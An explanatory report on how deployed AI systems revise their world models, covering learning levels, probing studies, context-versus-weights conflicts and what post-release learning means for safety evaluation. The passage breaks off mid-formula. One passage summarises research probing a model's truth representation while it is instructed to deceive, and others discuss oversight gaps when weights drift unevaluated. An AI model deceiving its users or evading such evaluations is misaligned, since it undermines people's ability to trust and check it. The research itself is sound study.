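# Which AI architectures revise their world models during deployment, and what that means for goals and oversight

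## What it means for a deployed system to revise its world model

A system's world model is whatever lets it predict how its surroundings behave, whether that is inside the system or in records it relies on. For a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this includes grammar, chemistry, the habits of people who write emails, and how thousands of programs work. Most of the world model forms before the system reaches any user. AI systems differ in how much of it can change afterwards and in what kind of change is possible. These differences matter because developers and governments do much of their safety testing before release and then rely on the results.

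### A coding assistant and a library that changed

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve. The developer then saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), tests it and puts it into service (deployment). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that finished training in January and therefore lacks information about libraries released in March.

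Version 3.0 of pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables of data, came out on January 21, 2026, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026). Suppose a programmer installs it in February and uses an assistant whose training ended in the autumn of 2025. The assistant's weights reflect the older version's function names, defaults and quirks. Nothing in the assistant has broken, but the library has changed. Data scientists call this concept drift, meaning a change in the data that a model has to predict. The term applies whether or not the assistant's own concepts change in response.

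The programmer can give the assistant new information through its context window, the text or other input that a model can take into account at once. The window includes typed questions, pasted documents and the assistant's own replies. A session is one continuous run of interaction held in a single context window. If the programmer pastes in the pandas release notes, the assistant may write different code for the rest of the session, even though its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. The effect ends with the session unless the system also has a memory store, meaning files or records outside the weights that it writes and reads across sessions.

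Some users do not realise that they have to give the model information about recent changes. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which people asked a chatbot for code that used the latest version of a library, as if the model kept itself up to date. In three of them, the model mentioned its training cutoff but still made suggestions. One user struggled with the resulting code, realised that it targeted an outdated version, and returned with a link to the official documentation.

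### World models and operative concepts

Researchers use "world model" in several senses, and some of their disagreements come from that. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a strict one. Let W be the world and α the process of observing it, so that α(w) is the input the network receives. Let f₁ be the first part of the network's computation, up to some internal state. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, typically a linear one, recovers from that internal state a simplified picture φ of the world:

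g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the state of a real living room and φ(w) is the robot's state on a floor plan. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. For instance, if an equally simple function could compute the floor plan directly from the camera image, the network does not count as having learned a world model.

Their definition covers only what is inside the network, so a lookup table that correctly predicts every position in tic-tac-toe does not count as having a world model. The broader sense given at the outset includes such a table. This report needs that broader sense because some deployed systems store much of their information about a user or a project in plain files.

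Li and colleagues distinguish operative concepts from information that a network may hold but that plays no part in what it does, and this distinction applies here unchanged. A concept is operative when the system draws a distinction and that distinction causally affects its behaviour. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one, so the neuron causally affected what the network wrote.

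Networks often contain information that has little effect on their output. Researchers commonly look for concepts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing probe for truth to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, while it judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. They split the model's internal activity into 16,384 components and removed chosen groups of them. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. On statements that had not been used to select the components, the gap was narrower, at 12.2 percent against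 8.5, so the components that mattered mainly to the probe did influence answers, but less than their prominence in the probe would suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes something similar in people, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

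In the coding assistant, a probe might detect "this project runs pandas 3.0" in the network's activity while the assistant keeps writing code for the old version. To show that the concept affects the code, someone has to alter or remove it and see the code change.

### Three depths of revision

The pandas 3.0 release contains different kinds of changes, including a new default for dates. Older versions measured time in nanoseconds by default, which caused errors for any date before 1678 or after 2262. Version 3.0 generally uses microseconds. An assistant that learns this makes a belief update, which means it changes what it takes to be true using concepts it already has. "Default", "nanosecond" and "date" mean what they meant before. Even a revision this small has to be selective. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the task as rewriting the belief affected by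 a single changed fact while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge alone.

A concept shift is a change in which cases an existing concept covers, or in how the concept affects decisions. When a program selected part of a table, older versions of pandas might return a copy, which the program could change without affecting the original table, or a view, which passed any changes through to the original. It was often hard to tell which. In version 3.0, every such result behaves as a copy. The line `prices["cost"][prices["year"] > 2020] = 100` might once have changed the table of prices, but now it never does. The assistant already had the concept of a copy, but the concept now covers far more cases. To change the original table, the assistant should now select and change the values in one step, and it can drop the extra copies that programmers used to make for protection.

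That could also be written down as one more fact. The two depths of revision differ in what the assistant does afterwards. If it can recite the new rule but still produces the old line of code, it has updated a belief without changing its working concept of a copy.

`pd.col` is new syntax that stands for a column of whatever table the program later supplies. An assistant that has only dealt with columns of particular tables needs a new concept for this, meaning a distinction it did not have before and now uses. Whether the concept is new depends on the system. An assistant that had met the same device in other libraries would only have to learn another name for it.

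Philosophers of probability have studied the difference between learning a fact and gaining a concept. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines someone who thinks a friend is liberal with probability 3/12, centrist with probability 2/12 and conservative with probability 7/12. The person then learns that the friend is not conservative. The standard rule, conditionalization, divides each remaining probability by their sum, 5/12, which gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. If the person instead acquires the concept "leftist" without learning any new fact, the old probabilities do not determine the new ones. One proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, requires only that the ratios between the old possibilities stay the same. Pettigrew rejects it with a case in which someone gives liberal, centrist and conservative a third each, then discovers that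 liberals divide into two schools and, knowing nothing more, gives each of the four positions a quarter. The person has reasonably gone from thinking liberal and conservative equally likely to thinking liberal twice as likely, which Reverse Bayesianism forbids.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson go further and argue that a gain in awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities, so no general rule separates the beliefs a new concept affects from those it doesn't. These arguments are about ideally rational agents, and a language model does not keep a table of probabilities that anyone could check. They still give a reason to expect that the side effects of a new concept will be harder to predict than those of a corrected fact.

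Measurements on real software changes fit the three depths only loosely. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries that appeared after their models' training data ended, and put both a description of the change and the new documentation into the prompt. Among the programs that made some attempt to follow the change, about 77 percent ran when the task was to replace a withdrawn function, 64 percent when the function was new, and 58 percent when a familiar function had changed its name, inputs or output. They suggest that a small change to a known function conflicts most strongly with what the model learned in training. The averages support this only weakly, because one model, CodeLlama-13B, scored just 14 percent on changed functions, and without it changed and new functions both come out near 63 percent. Withdrawn functions were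 easier partly because many of the replacements were older than the training cutoff. All eleven models had cutoffs before December 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

### Four levels of learning after release

Depth describes what kind of revision takes place. Where the system keeps it is a separate matter, and for that the most useful scheme comes from Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper of May 2026. They distinguish a frozen system from three levels of learning:

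| Level | What can change | How long it lasts | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over | Treats every question as if it were the first |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | Follows the release notes that the programmer pasted in |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Saves a note that the project uses pandas 3.0 and reads it next week |
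| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the system | Across sessions | Adjusts its weights after the programmer corrects its code |

"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary usage. People often call a chatbot frozen because its weights stay fixed, but a chatbot that uses earlier messages in the conversation belongs to the in-context level. A system can also operate at more than one level, as an assistant with a long conversation and a folder of notes does.

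The formal picture is short. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the system an internal state z, which may include previous inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights themselves. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output from a probability distribution

p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for any output the system could produce. After each turn an update mechanism moves z to a new value, which depends on the input, the output and any feedback from outside, such as an error message or a correction. For a frozen system z keeps its initial value for ever, so that the distribution depends on x alone.

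Suppose the programmer asks on Monday, and again on Friday, for code that sets the cost to 100 in every row after 2020. The input x is the same both times. If a note about pandas 3.0 entered the store on Wednesday, z is different on Friday, and so is the distribution over possible programs. The past can influence the output only through z. But z also carries information unrelated to the world model, such as a request for shorter answers, so a change in z does not by itself show that the assistant predicts anything differently. The level at which a change occurs also doesn't determine its depth, since a note in a file can introduce a new concept and a change to millions of weights may only correct a date.

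### Why a new release is a different case

Developers also update their models by training a new version to replace the old one. Version 2 of the coding assistant may know pandas 3.0 thoroughly. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from their levels, along with one-off fine-tuning by a user (further training on a chosen set of examples), because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

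Releases matter for oversight because each one has a date and someone who decided on it. Between releases, people use the same weights that the testers examined, and the developer can repeat the tests before the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with an assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, that assistant's weights differ from those that anyone evaluated, and no one has chosen a time to evaluate them again. The distinction is less clear when a developer repeatedly trains a deployed model on its users' interactions and releases the result, a practice known as live retraining, because use drives the changes even though the developer still decides on each release.

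### Six questions for comparing architectures

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) classifies learning systems by when they learn, where the resulting capability resides and how they make the update. People who oversee a deployed system also need to know how deep a revision goes, whom it affects and whether it can be reversed, which makes six questions in all.

1. What changes? *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sorts research on learning agents in this way: in-context learning changes nothing persistent, while a memory system changes an external record. Other designs change weights, a learned simulator or a growing list of hypotheses.
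2. How deeply does it change? The revision may be a belief update, a concept shift or a new concept. The deeper kinds matter most for a system with a goal, since a goal stated in concepts that the new world model no longer contains leaves the system in what theorists call an ontological crisis.
3. How fast? A pasted document can take effect in the next reply, whereas a change that depends on thousands of user corrections may take weeks.
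4. How long does it last? There is a direct way to find out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, notes that clearing the context, removing records or restoring earlier weights can test where an improvement persists. If the assistant forgets pandas 3.0 when the programmer opens a new session, the knowledge was in the context window.
5. How many users does it reach? A revision can stay within one conversation, follow one account, or reach everyone. The level alone does not decide this, because a developer can keep a separate store or separate weights for each user, or maintain one shared copy.
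6. Can anyone inspect it and undo it? A person can open a note that says "this project uses pandas 3.0", read it and delete it. For weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, no one knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, if one exists, and then loses everything useful that the system has learned since.

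## Language models whose weights stay fixed

Most chatbots and coding assistants run on weights that stay the same from one release to the next. The imaginary coding assistant is one of them, so its predictions about pandas depend on what it learned in training and what is currently in its context window.

### What training leaves in the weights

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its weights come to encode knowledge that can be roughly divided into features, factual associations and implicit rules. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to some property of the input, such as Python code or a sarcastic tone. A factual association links a subject to one of its attributes, such as dates in pandas (a Python library) to nanoseconds. An implicit rule describes how things behave, such as that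 a program fails if it tries to open a missing file, or that a dropped glass usually breaks. The model stores none of this as written statements, so researchers have to infer it from the model's predictions and internal activity.

Developers usually give a training cutoff, the date after which the model has no training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found several partial cutoffs within a single model, because different phases of training add knowledge of different ages. The declared cutoffs sometimes differed from the measured ones by months or years.

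### Board games and maps

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers debated whether all this amounts to a world model, and much of the early evidence came from the board game Othello. A linear probe could read the full board position from the internal activity of a small network trained only on lists of moves, with more than 99 percent accuracy, as *From Tokens to States* (2026) recounts. Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar in Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, whose activity encoded geographic locations and dates.

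These results showed that a network trained to predict text or moves can form an internal model of whatever generated them, but they didn't establish how much the network relied on that model. Probing results also changed when experimenters labelled the discs by whose turn it was instead of by colour. Other researchers examined the computations inside an Othello network and found something closer to a collection of separate rules of thumb.

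### The orbit experiment

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a trained network a few examples of a new task and watched how it extrapolated. Any learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. If a network has learned a world model, its extrapolations should follow the states of that world.

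Let φ(x) be the true state behind an input x, such as the board that results from a list of moves. The experimenters build a small dataset D in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tune the network on D, and call the resulting prediction function m_D. They repeat this with 100 datasets and compute two quantities:

R = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

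R is high when inputs that share a state get the same answer, and D is high when inputs with different states tend to get different answers. Both are needed because a network that gives every input the same answer has a perfect R but a D of zero.

On Othello, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Its preferred next move was legal about 90 percent of the time. When the experimenters fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to have grouped positions by the moves they permit, which is useful for predicting moves but less detailed than representing the full board. Training on games still helped with other questions about the board. The transformer judged which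 colour held more squares with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the same network without that training.

The best-known part of the study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. They then tested for Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

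F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which distance does not appear at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law all five times, so the test was passable.

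Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models whose training text covers Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now well behind the best, so it is weak evidence about current models.

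### Two replies from 2026

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the weights fixed and trained only a linear probe. Across 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the computation of the force.

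Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data. Every example had a star of the same mass, and the network lost much of its encoding of speed and distance while training on them. This is a good objection to the test on our own solar system, but a weaker one to the formula search, because the thousands of systems Vafa and colleagues used there had stars of many different masses. Fine-tuning can also make a failed network look competent. On a simulated supernova that none of the networks could predict well, full fine-tuning cut the average error in estimating energy from 140 percent to 18 percent.

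Even so, Internò and colleagues showed only that the orbit network contained information about force. It is still unknown whether the network used that information to make its predictions. *The Objective Decides* (2026) raises this problem for physics models in general.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn which were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear map from its tokens back to the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law of gravitation depends on the square of the distance, so a network that represents distance this poorly is unlikely to find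 it.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make the models robust. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less exactly (about 0.9), which resembles Kepler's description of orbits. When limited to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's equation needs, a network encoded the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9), which resembles Newton's explanation. The network given 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches, so training for accuracy alone would favour the Keplerian model.

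A weaker form of the original claim therefore holds. A network can predict very accurately without using the concepts a physicist would choose, and small design choices affect which concepts it learns. These networks were all small and trained on one kind of data, and nobody has run the full test on a large commercial model. But if the same holds for large models, good performance before release doesn't show which concepts produced it, and a model with fixed weights keeps those concepts until its developer replaces it.

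### What fixed weights rule out

A model with fixed weights cannot change permanently after release, because only the contents of its context window can vary. It can still handle much that is new, since the number of possible contexts is practically unlimited and a new one can activate old features in a combination that never occurred in training. An assistant that has never encountered `pd.col` may still follow a description of it by combining what it has learned about columns and placeholders. Long reasoning extends this further, because the model writes its intermediate steps into the window and each step becomes input for the next. New mathematical constructions, discussed under AI tools for scientific discovery, show how far recombination and reasoning can go. Search tools supply facts that did not exist when training ended. The next section covers how far a model's internal representations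 can shift within a session.

Fixed weights also fix how the model handles new information, including how readily it treats a document's claims as true. This matters most when the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

### A fact that changed after the cutoff

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." It also offered reasons why someone might think otherwise, such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis in CJR by Columbia University's Tow Center. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the news correctly.

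Two days later the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the weights probably still linked the presidency of Venezuela to Maduro and contained nothing about a raid. The search tool had added news reports to the model's context window, and the model answered from the question and the reports together. If a user opened a new session and no search ran, the model could give the old answer again.

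The decision whether to search is thus a weak point. Searching takes time and money, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions need it. CJR notes that they do not disclose how the routing works. Without a search, the model can only guess. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected facts whose values had changed after the cutoffs of several recent models. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the new value for 24 of 103 facts.

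### When the document and the weights disagree

A language model doesn't always accept a retrieved document over what it learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books, and added a sentence that gave a false answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 percent. When the model had first given its own answer in the conversation, both figures fell to about 85 percent. The false sentence had less effect on familiar facts. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95 percent of the obscure items and 72 percent of the well-known ones.

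The clearest evidence that stored associations survive comes from a further test that changed only the instruction. All five models gave the document's false answer every time when they were told to rely on the document alone. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in context, GPT-5.5 and Claude gave the false answer 6 percent and 8 percent of the time, respectively, so the document had overridden the stored answer without erasing it. The instruction worked less well on the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and DeepSeek V3 still gave the document's answer 71 percent of the time.

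Facts about who directed a film rarely change, so these numbers are limited evidence about news or software. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier experiments that included changeable and disputed facts. In those experiments, a fact's changeability predicted resistance to a contrary document better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and suggests that edits to a film's entry seldom reflect a real change in the facts. If the earlier result holds for current models, resistance is greatest for changeable facts, where up-to-date documents are most needed.

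No fixed policy about whom to believe can solve this. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give a short argument. Let π be the share of documents that are reliable, and suppose a rule such as "always follow the document" scores a when the document is reliable and b when it isn't. Its average score is

S(π) = π·a + (1 − π)·b

which is a straight line in π. "Always trust the weights" gives another straight line. The best score attainable at each value of π curves upwards, so any single line falls below it somewhere. Nor does it help to measure how strongly the two sources disagree, because the disagreement is the same whichever of them is wrong. The system needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often documents of this kind are right. For the coding assistant, the official pandas release notes deserve far more trust than an anonymous forum post. A model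 that believes nearly everything in its window is easy to correct and just as easy to mislead.

### How developers replace versions

While a retrieved document is in the context window, it can override an outdated association in the model. Removing the association requires new weights, which usually means waiting for the developer's next release, though live retraining shortens the wait.

A dated name such as GPT-4-0613 lets a customer or an auditor refer to one particular version. A name like "ChatGPT" refers to a product, and the developer can change the model behind it without an announcement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that there is little transparency about how often companies update their models. A company can also change a product's behaviour without changing the weights, by altering the search routing or the standing instructions in the context window. A programmer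 who gets different code on Friday than on Monday usually can't tell which kind of change happened.

Outsiders can partly check whether a developer has changed a model's weights by switching off the search tool and asking the model about events with known dates, as *LLMLagBench* does. If the model starts to answer questions about events after its previous cutoff, the developer has probably changed the weights. This test would miss an update that adds no recent knowledge, such as one that only changes when the model refuses a request.

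## How concepts shift within a single conversation

A model with fixed weights still computes something different in each new context. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call a representation, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into later ones, and the layer adds the result to the vector. The weights determine how the heads select information, but what they copy depends on the earlier tokens. "Apple" therefore ends up with different vectors in a recipe and in an article about phones.

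Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how a change of context moves a concept. Let r(w, τ) be the vector for the word w in context τ, and let τ₀ be a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w." The displacement is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

Researchers computed the displacement of about 1,000 words in sentences that drew attention to, for example, a typical situation or the feelings a word evokes. The words moved in different directions and by different amounts, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, though both correlations were modest. The pattern was similar enough across models that displacements in one helped predict those in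 another.

In these sentences the words kept their usual meanings. The task is harder for a model when a context gives familiar words relations that have nothing to do with their meanings.

### Sixteen words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, devised such a test, which they call graph tracing. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "opera", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours then produced a list of the words it landed on. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, received the list but not the grid and had to predict the next word.

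Park and colleagues averaged the vectors from each word's recent appearances, then plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough of the walk in context, the averages formed a slightly distorted 4-by-4 grid, with neighbouring words close together. In a version where the words lay on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

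To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors.

To illustrate the arithmetic, consider a 2-by-2 grid with "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "milk" and "sand" below them. If every pair of words starts at a squared distance of 2, then E = 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, because there are four neighbouring pairs and the formula counts each twice. If the context then brings neighbours to a squared distance of 1 and leaves the two diagonal pairs at 2, the words form a square and E falls to 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. Energy would also fall if all the words moved closer together, so later studies divide it by the same sum over all pairs. In this example, the normalized energy falls from 16/24,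 or 0.67, to 8/16, or 0.5.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions improved sharply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict.

Meanings from training sometimes persisted. Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two main directions in the model's activity still showed the calendar order, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. The model still learned to predict the scrambled order well, so a new arrangement can guide predictions without replacing the old one.

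### A map or a by-product of copying

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is two attention heads that together repeat earlier pairs of words. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the vector of the next word. An induction head then finds earlier occurrences of the current word and raises the probability of the words that followed them. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so repeating an earlier pair is always a valid step and requires no map.

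Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads. After roughly 1,000 words of context, the intact model put about 90 percent of its probability on valid next words. That fell to about 40 percent without the 32 strongest induction heads and about 30 percent without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads at random left it near 85 percent. The grid remained without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads.

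The previous-token heads can produce a grid because they mix each word with a neighbour. In the 2-by-2 example, the four words start as vectors a, b, m and s, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so the squared distance between any two is 2. Adding the average of its neighbours turns "apple" into a + (b + m)/2 and "bird" into b + (a + s)/2. Their difference is now (a − b + m − s)/2, so their squared distance falls to 1. "Apple" and "sand" have the same neighbours, so the additions cancel and their squared distance stays at 2. After one round of mixing, the four words therefore form a square, with adjacent words closer together than diagonal ones. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and got a clear 4-by-4 grid.

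Although previous-token heads operate from the first words of the walk, the grid becomes visible only much later, and Arditi acknowledges that this account does not explain the delay. There is also evidence that the model makes some use of the grid. The blogger jackransome tested this in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* by removing the three-dimensional part of Llama's activity that contained the grid. The probability on valid words fell from 89 to 70 percent, whereas removing a random part of the same size made no difference. The experiment covered only one arrangement of words in one model, but its result is hard to reconcile with the grid being purely a by-product.

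In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for copying in another way. They gave Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, a long walk on a 6-by-6 grid and then tested it on short new walks. Its predictions were hardly better when the same test walk had appeared once in the context. They take this as a sign that the model uses a learned representation of the grid. The result rules out copying whole sequences, but it doesn't rule out copying by an induction circuit, which needs only pairs of words, because a long walk contains most of those pairs.

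### Representations that the model does not use

Predicting the next step of a walk is close to what the walk demonstrates, but a world model should also help with other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in some context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model does not use it. This is the distinction between operative and merely readable concepts, applied to concepts that a model picks up during a session.

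They first confirmed that the grid appears in Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and OLMo-2-13B, all open models. Then they changed where the walk stood in the prompt. The models reliably continued with a valid word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens and an instruction before the answer. The grid was equally clear in both cases.

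A second test, called adaptive world modelling, requires the model to infer something the walk does not show directly. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "go to the word two squares down", and the model has to apply that rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models got about 40 percent right for both one-step and two-step rules.

That is only slightly better than guessing. With a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the new word, so a model that picked one of that word's neighbours at random would score 33.3 percent. The two-step rule blocks this shortcut but permits another. Its six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words, and no word can belong to two pairs, so a model that guessed among the three other unused words would also be right a third of the time.

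The models could follow the rule itself. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's grid coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75 percent. Longer walks did not help. The grid was also less clearly represented in the vectors of the example words than in those of the walk, which suggests that the models did not carry it over to the new task.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes once the prompt described the grid. When asked what structure a walk came from, they usually, though not always, identified a grid of the right size. Giving them the grid's size in advance improved their scores, but not to perfect. Newer reasoning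 models may do better.

Later work has shown that models can be prompted to use these representations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, arrangement of words and solved problems, so the model could not copy an answer from one to the next. Accuracy rose on nine models from seven families, including the newer Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. It rose even when the examples came from grids of a different shape.

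In a closer study of three Qwen3 models, a probe recovered the grid equally well with no examples or with 32. But with examples, the grid moved to a different part of the model's activity, and erasing it did more damage than without them, relative to erasing a random part of the same size. The examples seem to have taught the model to use information it already had. Matsutani and colleagues add that the improvement has other causes, such as learning to eliminate candidates. They found similar gains on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, on web tasks and on Othello.

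This suggests that the form of new information matters for the coding assistant. An explicit statement of how copies work in pandas 3.0 is more likely to help than a long file of code from which the assistant would have to infer the rule. A few solved problems from other libraries might help further. This is an extrapolation, though, because software documentation is far richer than word grids.

### Selecting among concepts the model already has

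Models do much better when a context points to a concept they learned in training. One way to describe this is as a change of belief about which concept is relevant. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, write it as

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c, x) p(c | x) dc

where x is the context, y is the output and c ranges over the concepts that might lie behind the text. As a story unfolds, p(c | x) shifts, for instance from happiness towards fear. The set of available concepts stays the same.

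Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, examined how a model might carry out this selection. They showed small open models four words that belong to one category, such as sports or birds, and recorded how the context changed the representation of the last word. To predict the change, they averaged the vectors that the four words have before any context acts on them, and multiplied the average by a matrix A:

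predicted change = A · s

where s is the average. The matrix strengthens some features and weakens others. It might strengthen "is a bird", say, and weaken "has a vowel as its second letter".

One fixed matrix predicted about as well as a more flexible method that could vary with the list, which suggests that the model does not have to work out afresh which features matter for each list. The matrix reached over 80 percent of the achievable score on new lists in most layers, and it also worked on categories absent from its fitting data. The changes also affected behaviour. When the researchers added the change typical of a category to the model's activity, the next word was more likely to be another member of that category.

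Lepori, Johnston and colleagues point out that, under this account, a model can't form a truly new concept because it can only combine features it already has. Most of the categories they used were familiar, so they did not test whether models can go further. Combining existing features may be enough for `pd.col`. The hidden grid is closer to a new concept because it relates words in a way that training never did, and the models had trouble using what they had picked up about it.

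### Conversations that reverse "true" and "false"

A conversation can also change how a model represents whole statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and paired each question with both "Yes" and "No". They trained a probe on the model's activity at that word to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. The probe defines a direction in the activity, with factual answers towards one end.

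To follow this direction through a conversation, they computed a margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

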